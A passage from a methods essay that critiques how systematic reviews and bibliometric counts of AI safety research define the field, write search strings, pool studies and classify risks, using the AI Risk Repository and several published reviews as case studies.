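### The Emerging Technology Observatory's count

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts a much larger literature, including journals and preprints. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles published between 2018 and 2023, or 2% of all AI research. For 2019 to 2024, ETO's *AI Safety* page credits American organizations with 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000.

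ETO defines AI safety as research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions. The definition covers robustness, explainability, bias and alignment, but excludes most work on privacy and most policy research. Silva and Oduro would put much of this literature under reliability or ethics.

According to ETO's documentation, staff labeled 2,806 articles by hand and wrote 83 simple rules, mostly based on keywords, publication venues and dates. They used these rules to train a classifier, which in tests found 79.8% of the safety articles with a precision of 73.1%. If both rates held for the whole literature, the articles wrongly included would nearly offset those missed, and the true number of safety articles from 2018 to 2023 would be about 41,000. Precision may well be lower in practice, because staff had picked many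 of the labeled articles for their likely connection to safety, and such articles are much rarer in AI research as a whole.

The human coders had trouble with the definition too. When other researchers independently labeled 256 of the articles, they agreed with the first coder on only 75%. ETO doesn't report a kappa, but it would be 0.5 if each coder had marked half the articles as relevant. A better classifier would not fix this disagreement, since it would still learn from the disputed labels.

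The count based on the broad definition also grew more slowly. ETO's count roughly quadrupled in the five years to 2023, while Silva and Oduro's rose almost fivefold in the three years to 2023, from 34 papers to 160. The two counts also draw on different collections of papers, so the definition may not explain the whole difference in growth.

### Word senses and definitions

A language model can resolve much of the ambiguity that makes database searches imprecise. Silva and Oduro chose one partly because "alignment" can mean matching images or matching human values, and "bias" can be statistical or social. A person can usually tell the meaning from the abstract, and a model can screen all 69,290 abstracts. But when Silva and Oduro reviewed the first-stage disagreements, they found that the model had mistakenly kept some papers on statistical bias as ethics papers.

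A language model can only screen the papers it is given. Before Gemini screened anything, Roytburg and Miller's keyword filter had removed about 90,000 papers, including any safety papers that used unfamiliar terms. A team with enough resources can avoid this loss by having the model screen every abstract.

The meaning of "robustness" may be clear from context in a paper about blurred road signs, but people would still disagree about whether the paper belongs in AI safety, and a model can't settle that from context either. For screening, the choice of definition seems to matter more than the choice of model. Two models from different companies made nearly the same first-stage decisions when they had the same definitions, whereas two studies with different definitions disagreed about most of the safety papers.

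A team can make its choice of definition visible by classifying the same abstracts under both a narrow and a broad definition and publishing every paper's label. Silva and Oduro say they will release their labels, so a reader who thinks robustness belongs in AI safety could include the papers in the reliability class and recount.

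## Combining studies that use one word for different things

After a team agrees which papers belong in its review, it has to decide which results it can combine. Two experiments can both qualify as studies of robustness and still measure different properties. Averaging their results makes sense only if they measured the same property, or if the team knows how they differ and allows for it.

The **jingle fallacy** is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the **jangle fallacy** is assuming that they differ because their names do. The psychologist Truman Kelley paired the terms in a 1927 book on educational tests. Some tests of "emotional intelligence" mostly measure personality or ordinary intelligence, so treating their scores as something new would be a jangle fallacy. *The AI risk repository* gives "privacy" as an example of one name for two things, because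 the word can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or a government spying on people.

The jingle fallacy leads a review team to average unrelated quantities, while the jangle fallacy leads it to split the evidence on one question into groups that may each be too small to show an effect.

### Grouping studies before pooling them

A meta-analysis is a weighted average of the studies' results. Each study's weight is usually 1 divided by the square of its standard error, which measures how much the result could vary by chance, so more precise studies count for more. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) allows Cochrane authors to pool studies only if the participants, interventions, comparisons and outcomes are similar enough to give a meaningful answer. The studies don't have to be identical, so the antidepressant review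 could still pool trials of different drugs.

Papers' own labels are as unreliable for grouping studies as for selecting them. In *Summarizing study characteristics and preparing for synthesis*, McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues (2024) therefore advise reviewers to describe every study in terms defined in the review's protocol, and to compare the studies in a table before grouping them.

One of their examples is a review of ways to help pregnant women stop smoking, which sorted the main interventions into six groups. The counseling group had 54 studies. In one, health educators gave 15 minutes of advice and women could win $100 prizes. In another, midwives directed women to self-help manuals. The definitions covered borderline cases in advance. A guaranteed voucher counted as an incentive, but a lottery ticket combined with counseling counted as counseling.

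Outcomes need the same treatment. In a review of arthritis education, the trials measured pain in several ways, and the reviewers had ranked the measures beforehand, with overall pain first and pain on walking second. This prevented anyone from choosing whichever measure gave the best result. A protocol for a review of robustness could list outliers, adversarial inputs and distribution shift as separate outcomes.

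### I-squared

After grouping the studies, reviewers check whether the results differ by more than chance would explain, which statisticians call heterogeneity. The most common measure is I², the percentage of the variation between results that comes from heterogeneity and not from chance. For *k* studies:

**Q = sum of (study's result − pooled result)² ÷ (study's standard error)²**

**I² = (Q − (k − 1)) ÷ Q × 100%, or 0% if this is negative**

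In Deeks and colleagues' rough guide for randomized trials, heterogeneity might not matter if I² is between 0% and 40%, and it is considerable if I² is between 75% and 100%. The ranges in between overlap, partly because I² is very uncertain when there are only a few studies.

I² is calculated from studies' numerical results, so it can't show that two studies measured different things if their results happen to be similar. It also depends on the studies' precision, so it can be high when large studies have trivially different results and low when small studies have importantly different ones.

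### A worked example: five studies of robustness

Suppose five studies report that a new training method improves robustness. Each compares the method with ordinary training and gives the gain in accuracy, with a standard error of 2 percentage points.

| Study | What the researchers tested | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Outliers in the training data | 3 |
| B | Outliers in the training data | 5 |
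| C | Adversarial inputs | 12 |
| D | Adversarial inputs | 14 |
| E | Distribution shift | 1 |

A team that pools all five gets one conclusion, and a team that groups them first gets three.

| Conclusion about | Studies | Average gain (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Robustness"** | 5 | 7 | 5.2 to 8.8 |
| **Outliers** | 2 | 4 | 1.2 to 6.8 |
| **Adversarial inputs** | 2 | 13 | 10.2 to 15.8 |
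| **Distribution shift** | 1 | 1 | −2.9 to 4.9 |

The pooled estimate is a gain in robustness of about 7 points, and the narrow interval makes it look reliable. But a hospital with a new scanner should expect a gain of about 1 point, and possibly none. A company worried about attacks would underestimate the benefit by almost half if it relied on the pooled estimate. Deeks and colleagues warn that this kind of average may describe an effect that doesn't exist in any population.

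I² is 88% here, so the team should notice a problem. It might then use a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effects vary around an average. The estimate stays at 7, but the 95% prediction interval, which shows where the true effect in a similar new study would probably fall, runs from −9 to 23. This interval better reflects how much the results vary, but the model treats that variation as random when the table already suggests a cause.

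I² can be 0% even when the studies measure different things. If the five gains had been 6, 8, 6, 8 and 7, the average would still be 7 and I² would be 0%, even though only one study tested distribution shift. I² would also be 0% with the original gains if the studies had been small enough to have standard errors of 8 points.

A pooled figure could answer the broader question of whether the method helps when anything goes wrong with the data, but only if the team weighted each problem by how often it occurs in practice. Otherwise, the average depends on which problems researchers chose to study. If four more teams tested adversarial inputs and each found a gain of 13, the pooled gain would rise to 9.7, even though the method had not changed.

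### Indirect evidence

Medical reviewers often rate the certainty of their conclusions with a system called GRADE. *Reasons for Downgrading the Certainty of Evidence for Indirectness* lists GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating: imprecise results, inconsistent results, publication bias, flaws in the studies and indirect evidence. Evidence is indirect if the studies' populations, interventions or outcomes differ from those in the review question, or if no study compared the treatments with each other.

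In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt (2025) tells reviewers to judge how likely each substantial difference between a study and the review question is to change the size of the effect. For a question about distribution shift, only study E provides direct evidence. Studies C and D tested something else and found a far larger gain, so a team that relied on them should lower its certainty rating.

Under GRADE, reviewers should also give each subgroup its own summary if the difference between them is credible (*Core GRADE 3*, 2025). The criteria for credibility include whether chance could explain the difference, whether the reviewers predicted it, and whether the comparison was made within studies or between them. The 9-point gap between outliers and adversarial inputs is too large for chance to explain. But it comes from different studies, which may also have used different models or data. An experiment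 that tested one model on all three problems would provide stronger evidence.

These safeguards work only if a reviewer notices the difference in meaning. If the word "robustness" appears in both the review question and the papers, a reviewer may see no reason to call the evidence indirect. A data extraction form should therefore have separate columns for what the researchers did to the data and what they called it.

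### Classifying studies and counting votes

Software engineers pool results less often than medical researchers do. They have few randomized trials. Their measures also vary from study to study, so it may not make sense to average the results of two studies of the same technique. A team can still classify the studies by technique, setting or type of evidence, because classification doesn't require a common scale.

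Classification becomes misleading when a team counts the papers for and against a claim and treats the majority as the answer. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, call this vote counting and consider it unacceptable when the votes depend on statistical significance. Two studies can find the same effect, but if only the larger one reaches significance, the smaller one counts as a vote against the claim.

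More studies can make this worse. Suppose a treatment works, but each study has only a 30% chance of a significant result. The chance that most studies will find one is about 5% with 10 studies and 0.1% with 50.

McKenzie and Brennan accept a simpler count of how many results point each way, if the papers report nothing better. The count ignores the size of the effects and of the studies. In the robustness example, all five results are positive, so the doubtful 1-point gain counts as much as the 14-point one. Even five results that agree are weak evidence, since five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time.

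Reviewers often count votes without realizing it when they write that "most studies found" an improvement. McKenzie and Brennan add that if studies are too diverse for a meta-analysis, the same objection applies to other methods of synthesis. If a team won't average results for three kinds of robustness because they differ too much, counting those results together doesn't solve the problem.

### How the AI Risk Repository found its sources

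The AI Risk Repository combines classifications instead of results. Researchers at MIT, the University of Queensland and elsewhere collected documents that propose a general classification of AI risks, extracted each risk and sorted them all into shared categories. To match their search string, a paper needed at least one term from each of three groups:

- **AI:** "artificial general intelligence", "artificial intelligence", AGI or AI
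- **Frameworks:** `taxonom*`, framework or review
- **Risks:** hazard, harm or risk

On April 4, 2024, they searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of English-language papers in Scopus, and used the same search string on seven preprint servers. Two people screened the results independently with ASReview, an active learning program. In an earlier trial on 23 records, they had agreed on 21.

They planned to stop when they had met four conditions:

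- they had found all four papers they already knew to be important
- they had screened at least twice the estimated number of relevant records
- they had screened more than 10% of the records
- the last 50 records contained nothing relevant.

They met all but the first. One of the four known papers was still several thousand places down the list. The team attributes this to a bug, but unusual wording may have contributed, because the first model ranked records by the words they contained. When the team switched to a model that compares the meanings of sentences, the paper appeared within the first two records. The team would have had no sign of the problem without a known paper to look for.

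The screeners read 7,945 titles and abstracts and left 9,343 records unread under their stopping rules. They then checked 91 full texts.

| Source | Records or documents found | Included |
|---|---|---|
| Database search | 13,171 | 21 |
| Citations and first round of expert advice | 4,192 | 22 |
| Expert suggestions, May 2024 to March 2025 | 44 | 22 |
| Expert suggestions, March to December 2025 | 78 | 9 |

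(The first two rows add up to 17,363 records, slightly more than the published total of 17,288.)

The search string therefore supplied 21 of the 74 documents, or 28%. The share of expert suggestions that qualified fell from half to about one in nine. This could mean that the repository now holds most eligible documents, or that the suggestions have become less suitable.

The repository has grown with each update. It contained more than 700 risks when MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, announced it. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added about 200 risk categories from nine documents, and the total is now 1,725.

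### Best-fit framework synthesis

The team sorted the risks by best-fit framework synthesis, which starts from somebody else's categories and adapts them:

1. Choose a published framework that suits the purpose.
2. Sort the data into its categories.
3. Look for themes in whatever doesn't fit, then add or change categories.
4. Repeat until the categories can hold all the relevant data.

Starting from an existing framework is quicker than inventing categories from nothing, but that framework influences the final one. The team tried to limit this influence by recording each risk in its author's words and sorting it by what the author wrote, without guessing what the author meant.

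It used the method twice because some documents described how risks arise and others described the harm. For the Causal Taxonomy, it started with a 2016 classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which covered when and why an AI system becomes dangerous. After three rounds, the taxonomy had three parts:

- **Entity:** documents attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to people.
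- **Intent:** 35% were intentional and 35% were not.
- **Timing:** 62% arose after a system went into use and 13% before.

The remaining risks in each part were mixed or unclear.

The team started the Domain Taxonomy from a 2022 list by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which grouped risks from language models into six areas. The risks that didn't fit these areas mostly concerned failures of AI systems, security weaknesses, and competition or poor governance. The final version has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains.

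| Domain | Example of a risk |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | A system works less well for some groups |
| Privacy and security | An attacker exploits a weakness in a model |
| Misinformation | A model gives false information by mistake |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Somebody uses AI to develop a weapon |
| Human-computer interaction | A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot |
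| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Automation makes jobs worse |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | A system pursues goals that conflict with human ones |

Safety is one of seven domains, and the team added it because the original list had no suitable place for such risks. The safety domain covers conflicting goals, dangerous capabilities, lack of robustness, lack of transparency, the welfare of AI systems and interactions between several systems. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, research on almost any of the seven domains could count as AI safety.

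### Collecting classifications without defining safety

The team collected classifications, so it did not have to decide whether bias or unemployment is a safety problem. Readers can use one domain or all seven, depending on how broadly they define safety. The taxonomy also separates some risks that share a name. For example, it puts leaks of personal data under privacy and malicious surveillance under misuse.

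The collection covers more subdomains than any one of its sources. The average document mentions risks from eight of the 24, and the most thorough covers 20. Because the categories don't belong to one research community, people can also apply them to other material. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes a tool that shows risks, incidents and governance documents side by side for each subdomain.

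The team still had to define an AI risk. It used the possibility of an "unfortunate occurrence" linked to developing or deploying AI, and discarded 87 entries that didn't fit. After registering the protocol, it added a rule excluding documents about a single category of risk. That rule would exclude a detailed classification of adversarial attacks, so the repository is better at distinguishing robustness from discrimination than at distinguishing kinds of robustness.

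Keeping the original wording also keeps its ambiguities. One entry is "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift". Attacks belong under privacy and security, and distribution shift belongs under safety, but the team's rule was to put each risk in the single most relevant category. One person usually made that choice, and the team has not tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way.

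The counts have the same limits as any vote count. More than 75% of the documents mention risks from the safety domain, but that doesn't show that those risks are likely or severe, and the repository measures neither. The documents also aren't independent. Three have Weidinger as first author, and one of those supplied the original categories.

### What the search string could have missed

The string has no term for "machine learning", "language model" or "algorithm", so it could find a paper on the risks of machine learning only if the record also mentioned AI. The framework terms leave out "classification", "typology" and "survey". The team lists "overview" among its chosen terms, but the printed string omits it. One included document is titled "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks".

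The risk terms do not include "danger", "threat" or "failure". Yampolskiy's "Taxonomy of pathways to dangerous artificial intelligence", the starting point for the Causal Taxonomy, has none of the three risk terms in its title, so the search string could have matched it only through the abstract or keywords.

Citation searching and expert advice probably recovered many of the documents that the search string missed. Missing one more would hardly change the count for a risk that dozens of documents mention, but it would matter more for a rare risk. Only two documents cover the welfare of AI systems, which the team presents as a gap in existing frameworks, and finding one more would raise that count by half.

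## How searches shaped published overviews of AI safety

The AI Risk Repository could recover much of what its search string missed, because experts kept suggesting documents. Many overviews of AI safety rely more on a single search, and some of their findings can result from how the search string was worded.

Some faults in these searches are errors that stop a search string from doing what the team intended. Others are choices, such as a definition that other people would reject, or limits, such as a database that holds no forum posts. A published search string shows what a search could find, but readers usually have to infer which papers it missed, because nobody retrieved them.

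### Comparing subfields with unequal strings

In *AI Safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted papers published between 1985 and 2019. They wrote 13 search strings, most for a single topic. They adjusted the strings by hand in Scopus until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant, then used them in Google Scholar and Web of Science, another large database.

The 90% figure measures precision. Juric and colleagues did not estimate recall, which can vary widely between search strings with the same precision. A short string can reach 90% and still find most of the papers on a topic with a distinctive name, but when a topic's vocabulary is ambiguous, the extra conditions needed to reach 90% also remove many relevant papers. Suppose two topics each have 1,000 papers, and the strings find 800 on one and 200 on the other. At 90% precision, the team would count about 889 papers for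 the first topic and 222 for the second.

Five of the strings show how much their breadth varied.

| Topic | Search string |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | `("interpretable" OR "interpretability") AND "artificial intelligence"` |
| AI policy | `"AI policy" OR "AI governance"` |
| Adversarial robustness | `"adversarial examples"` |
| Distributional shift | `"Artificial intelligence" AND "distributional shift" AND ("generalization" OR "safety")` |
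| Value alignment | `("value alignment" OR "alignment problem") AND "artificial" AND "ethics"` |

The team searched every field of each record for all topics except privacy. In Scopus, these fields include the titles of the works a paper cites. The interpretability string therefore matches any paper with the two required terms anywhere in its record. The AI policy string requires one of two exact phrases, so it would miss a paper on "regulating artificial intelligence" unless one of them appeared elsewhere in the record. The string for distributional shift sets three conditions and doesn't match "distribution shift", a common name for the same thing. That omission looks like an error, but the strings differ in breadth because the team chose to hold precision constant.

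Juric and colleagues concluded that interpretability was contributing most to the field's growth, and that AI policy had produced no significant amount of work before 2018. Neither comparison is reliable, because the differences between topics could come from the different search strings used for each. The late start of AI policy may also reflect when the phrase "AI policy" became popular. Growth within a topic is more reliable, since the team used the same string for every year, and the general increase after 2015 is probably real.

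The broad interpretability search string may also explain an odd list of the field's leading techniques, which Juric and colleagues compiled from the papers' keywords. Decision trees appear 1,017 times, and fuzzy systems, which follow rules such as "if the room is fairly warm, run the fan slowly", appear 929 times. Reinforcement learning isn't on the list, although the team considers it very important for value alignment. Juric and colleagues suggest that researchers were starting to combine fuzzy systems with deep learning to make up for deep learning's weaknesses.

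A simpler explanation is that researchers on fuzzy systems and decision trees had long called their models "interpretable", meaning that a person can read the rules. This is an inference, but the list of journals supports it. *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most technical papers in the collection (249), and *Applied Soft Computing* came fifth with 154. Soft computing includes fuzzy systems. Papers on fuzzy systems and decision trees could pass the 90% test because they are about interpretable models, even if nobody wrote them to make AI safer.

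The team left out one topic, verifiability (whether people can prove that a system meets its requirements), because they could not write a search string that returned relevant enough results. A reader who sees only the graphs might think nobody was working on verifiability.

Juric and colleagues acknowledge that their search strings could have produced counts that were too high or too low. They also mention unpublished research, the growing number of journals and not having read all the papers. These caveats apply to every count, but the paper still ranks the topics.

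### The word "robust" and the largest group of risks

Public discussion increasingly treated AI safety as the prevention of existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wrote *AI Safety for Everyone* to see whether published research fitted that description.

A search on November 1, 2023 covered titles, abstracts and author keywords in Web of Science and Scopus. The search string required a term for AI, a match for safe*, robust* or align*, and a word connected with some stage of a system's life cycle. The last requirement excludes very little, because the accepted words include "system", "framework", model*, data* and train*, and almost any abstract on machine learning contains at least one of them.

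The preprint of the review misspells one of these terms as decomission*, with a single "m", so it cannot match "decommission". The error is nearly harmless because the search joins the terms with OR. It would miss a paper on decommissioning an AI system only if the record contained none of the other 17 terms, which include "system". If the search had required this term with AND, the misspelling would have excluded almost every paper.

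It is harder to explain why such a broad string returned only 2,666 records after the team removed duplicates. Balendran and colleagues screened 6,920 records on robustness in healthcare alone, from a search eight months earlier. The preprint lists no restriction on venues or on the number of results that would explain the difference. An unreported filter seems the most likely explanation, though this is an inference. The number of results for each query would settle the question. The team promises to release the selected papers and the analysis code, but a list of selected papers can't show what happened to the other records.

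Following citations from 11 influential papers added 117 candidates, and the team included 383 papers in all, about 14% of those it screened. It sorted them into eight types of risk, from most to least common:

1. noise and outliers
2. lack of monitoring, which includes work on interpretability
3. system misspecification, or misunderstanding what a system should do
4. lack of control enforcement, which includes goals that conflict with human preferences
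5. unsafe exploration, when a system does something harmful while learning by trial and error
6. adversarial attacks
7. non-stationary distributions, when data change over time
8. undesirable behavior, which includes the papers on existential risk.

The stem robust* in the search string probably helped to put noise and outliers first. Statisticians usually use "robust" to mean resistant to outliers, so the string retrieves their papers. The string has no equivalent stem for monitoring or control, such as interpretab* or corrigib* (a corrigible system lets people correct it). This explanation fits the included papers. In Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's map of terms that appear together, one of four clusters covers resistance to noise and outliers in support vector machines and random forests, which are older methods of classifying data.

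The search string can't be the whole explanation, however, because lack of monitoring came second even though the string had no stem for it. The word "outlier" may also have contributed. The most cited papers in the largest group include a method for detecting inputs unlike a model's training data, which is a different problem from detecting outliers in statistics. The review also discusses such inputs under non-stationary distributions, the second smallest group, so the two groups partly overlap. Anyone with the selected papers could measure the effect of robust* by removing those that match neither safe* nor align* and ranking the risks again.

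The eligibility criteria should have removed some of the purely statistical work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh rejected any paper whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. This is sensible if AI safety means research that aims at safety, but it favors papers that state that aim. It can admit a paper on noisy data that mentions safety in one sentence of its introduction, and it might exclude a paper on stopping a runaway robot because its authors thought the need was too obvious to state. The preprint does not report how often the screeners agreed.

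Another criterion excluded papers that were too specific to one application. It probably removed a lot of practical work on cars and factories, so it would have weakened the review's main conclusion.

The conclusion that AI safety research addresses a wide range of practical problems in current systems still holds, because it requires only that many such papers exist. The claim that very little research concerns existential risk is less secure, because it depends on proportions. Silva and Oduro's narrower definition of safety would have put much of the work on noise in their separate reliability class. The search also left out the forums where people often discuss existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also argue that AI safety extends the older tradition of safety engineering. They may be right, but a search for safe* and robust* was likely to find papers that resemble work on safety and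 reliability.

The review discloses most of its limits. It states that it excludes most preprints, that forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are central to some communities, and that the choice of keywords for each paper may have introduced bias. It recommends treating the findings with caution.

*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), an article on the website Tech Policy Press, gave policymakers a simpler version of the review. It said that only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and that roughly two-thirds proposed or tested ways to reduce risks. The article calls all 383 papers peer-reviewed, but the review says "primarily", because the team had also followed citations to influential preprints. The article does not mention the search terms or the forums missing from the search. Kasirzadeh still describes existential risk as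 a legitimate research topic, and argues only that extinction by a superintelligent system should not dominate policy.

### From 383 papers to 1,780

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) expanded the dataset from their review to compare safety research with ethics research in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They added papers, including preprints, from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and applied the same criteria as before. This gave them 1,780 safety papers. If that total includes all 383 of the original papers, they make up about a fifth of it.

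For ethics, the team took all 1,775 papers from two conferences, AIES and FAccT, so a paper from either one counts as ethics even if it is about adversarial attacks. To count as safety, a paper had to match a search string or come from a listed source, and then pass a screening of its motivation. The team chose these unequal rules partly because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own.

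The new collection gives a different picture of AI safety. In 2025, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh described a field that continued ordinary safety engineering and had few papers on existential risk. In 2026, they write that safety research "has primarily embodied an anticipatory approach" to risks from AI capabilities, and they find the vocabulary of catastrophic risk only in the safety papers. Some of the change may be real, because the second collection runs to July 2025. The second paper also compares safety with ethics, which draws attention to what is distinctive about safety. But the team took its list of laboratories and researchers from earlier surveys of AI safety, which probably brought in more work on advanced systems than the database search had found. This suggests that a large part of the difference comes from how the same two researchers collected their papers.

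They also had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, score each paper on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They used these scores to sort the papers into four groups.

| Group | Engages with the other field | Combines ideas from both | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | 32 |
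| Compartmentalized coexistence | No | Yes | 72 |
| Disengagement | No | No | About 3,373 |

About 20% of the disengaged papers concerned robustness, compared with none of the bridging or confrontation papers. The collection began with a search for robust*, so it was bound to contain such work, but that search can't account for all of it. The 20% corresponds to about 681 papers, so even if all 383 papers from the first review had been about robustness, roughly 300 must have come from elsewhere. The finding that no bridging papers concerned robustness therefore still holds, though the contrast might have been smaller with another collection.

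The main figure, that 95.4% of the papers are disengaged, is harder to interpret. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to engage with the tensions between the two fields, but the scores can't show whether a refusal took place. A paper on training robot arms gets the lowest score because it has no reason to mention AI ethics, and the study counts it as disengaged. This is a jingle fallacy, because "disengagement" has a different meaning in the study's theory than in its count. A comparison with two other neighboring fields would show whether 95.4% is unusually high.

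The boundaries between the groups are also uncertain. To check the model, the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves. Their initial agreement was moderate for engagement (a kappa of 0.48) and lower for the combination of ideas (0.38). Where scores differed, they read the model's explanations and changed their own scores if they found the explanation justified. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but by then both researchers had read the same explanations.

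### Sixteen articles on artificial general intelligence

A search can also make a field look almost empty. McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, looked for research on the dangers of AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. In August 2020, they searched Scopus, Web of Science and the library of the Association for Computing Machinery. Their string had two groups of terms:

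- **The technology:** "artificial general intelligence", "artificial superintelligence", "strong AI", "technological singularity" and "technological explosion"
- **The danger:** safety, security, `risk*`, `danger*`, `threat*`, `accident*`, `value*`, "unintended behaviour" and "societal impacts"

The printed version has no brackets around the groups. Web of Science processes AND before OR, so a search without brackets would have returned every paper containing a word such as "security" or "values", whether or not the paper mentioned AI. The actual search returned only 58 records, so the team must have used brackets or separate search boxes, and the error is in the report rather than the search.

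| Step | Articles |
|---|---|
| Found in the three databases | 136 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 97 |
| Left after reading titles and abstracts | 17 |
| Left after reading full texts | 11 |
| Added from reference lists | 5 |
| **Included** | **16** |

The search string's vocabulary is one reason the review found so few articles. The string omits "AGI", "human-level AI", and "superintelligence" without "artificial" in front. McLean and colleagues write that the literature lacks standard terms, and they list "superintelligent AI" and "high-level machine intelligence" among the names they found, but their string contains neither. The search term "technological explosion" is probably a mistake for "intelligence explosion", the usual name for rapid self-improvement by AI, which the review uses in its introduction. The database search also missed five of the 16 articles, which came from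 reference lists. Its recall was 69% if those 16 were all that existed, and lower if others remain unfound.

A larger reason is the team's restriction on publication type. The team accepted only journal articles in English and excluded conference papers, books, preprints and reviews. Of the documents on AI safety that Juric and colleagues had found a few months earlier, 48% were conference papers and only 40% were journal articles. McLean and colleagues also cite a 2015 survey of catastrophic risks from such systems, in which fewer than a third of the 314 sources were peer-reviewed journal articles.

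The criteria are also difficult to apply. They exclude commentaries on different viewpoints about human-level AI, yet eight of the 16 included articles are philosophical discussions, and another team could easily distinguish between the two differently.

McLean and colleagues sort the risks into six categories, including loss of control, unsafe goals and poor management. An article missed by the search could add a category to this list but not remove one. McLean and colleagues also conclude that there is little peer-reviewed literature on the subject, but computer science conferences use peer review too. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that, by August 2020, few journal articles had discussed these risks using these terms.

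The reviewers were also surprised to find nothing on military uses, and suggested that such research might be secret or might not focus on risk. Their search may instead have missed research that was presented at a conference or used another name for the technology.

The review acknowledges that it may have missed eligible articles, that the formats it excluded may contain relevant work, and that computer scientists normally publish at conferences. It nevertheless describes its search terms as comprehensive and warns that policymakers may not take the risks seriously when so few peer-reviewed articles exist. A wider search might have found more research and given policymakers a different impression.

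### 333 sources without a search string

In *The AI Safety Paradox*, written for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that supports the safety of infrastructure, Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) analyzed 333 sources, more than 20 times as many as McLean and colleagues. The difference is weak evidence of how much research exists on either subject, because Coldicutt and colleagues accepted news reports, newsletters, preprints and social media posts as well as academic papers.

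The review's methodology section mentions only a range of methods and gives no search string. The team allowed 20 days for the search, mostly in November 2025, and concentrated on India, China, Kenya, the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. As an ordinary literature review that doesn't claim to be systematic, it wasn't required to publish a search string, but without one readers can't tell what the team may have missed.

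The review starts from an engineer's idea of safety, which concerns the reliable operation of systems such as power grids, railways and water supplies. It then extends the term to worker safety, which covers the low-paid people who label training data, and environmental safety, which covers the mining, electricity and water that AI depends on. A database search for safe* would miss many of the papers relevant to this review, because a study of water use by data centers is more likely to mention sustainability than safety.

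The "paradox" in the title is that measurable improvements in safety often come with new harms, sometimes to different people. For example, AI cameras can protect workers in a dangerous factory while depending on exploited workers elsewhere to label the images. Readers can check individual cases through the references, but not how often the pattern occurs, because they don't know how the team chose its sources or whether it looked equally hard for cases that didn't fit.

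Some of the review's other findings also follow partly from choices made at the start. The review concludes that people with little power, including workers in poorer countries, bear a disproportionate share of the harms. The evidence it describes may well justify that conclusion, but the team had already chosen worker safety as one of its three themes. A review that started with hospital patients would probably have covered the benefits more fully.

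Coldicutt and colleagues note that people dispute what safety means in AI, and that new risks appeared almost daily during their research. They present the review as a starting point for a later study of how to adopt AI safely in engineered systems. The review suits that purpose because a team planning a study needs a range of problems to consider more than it needs an exact count of them.

### Low yield as a finding

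*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, the October 2026 review of AI safety for people under 18, draws a conclusion from how little it found. It covered conferences on human-computer interaction, responsible AI and security. A record had to contain a word for young people, such as youth, `child*` or `student*`, a word for AI, such as chatbot or LLM, and one of the words safety, risks or harms.

| Conference | Main subject | Records found | Papers included |
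|---|---|---|---|
| CHI | Human-computer interaction | 209 | 71 |
| CSCW | Human-computer interaction | 64 | 10 |
| DIS | Human-computer interaction | 19 | 4 |
| FAccT | Responsible AI | 35 | 10 |
| AIES | Responsible AI | 14 | 2 |
| IEEE S&P | Security | 394 | 1 |
| USENIX Security | Security | 12 | 1 |
| SOUPS | Security | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **750** | **100** |

The three security conferences supplied more than half of the records but only three of the included papers. The review calls the limited amount of relevant work at these conferences "itself a finding" for the research communities concerned.

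The search string may have contributed to both numbers. IEEE S&P and USENIX Security publish similar research, yet one returned 394 records and the other 12, probably because they belong to different digital libraries and one library searched much more of each paper. In the full text of a computing paper, `child*` can match "child process", a program started by another program, and `student*` can match a note thanking graduate students. If so, the 394 records mostly reflect ambiguous search terms rather than hundreds of chances for security researchers to study young people.

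The string could also have missed relevant security papers, which often discuss attacks, threats and vulnerabilities. A study of how to hijack a talking toy could use those words and none of the required ones, or refer to the toy's "voice assistant", which isn't among the terms for AI. The published string also includes "risks" and "harms" without truncation, so a database that matches exact words would miss "risk" and "harm". Missing the singular forms would be an error, but the preference for words common in human-computer interaction looks deliberate.

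The team could test its finding by reading a year of proceedings from one security conference and checking how many of the eligible papers its search string had found. The review included only three papers, so finding three more would double the total. Security research on this subject may be scarce, but the search is weak evidence of that.

The review's main finding is that researchers have proposed protections for most of the risks to young people but have built few of them and evaluated even fewer. This finding depends on which conferences the review searched. The search covered none of the main machine-learning conferences, where researchers often test safety filters, and it omitted Interaction Design and Children, a conference on technology for young people. One person screened the records and consulted a colleague only about borderline cases. The finding is reasonably secure as a description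 of research at CHI, which supplied 71 of the 100 papers, but it doesn't show that protections remain untested everywhere. The review's recommendations are mostly for researchers in human-computer interaction.

### Two strings for systemic risk

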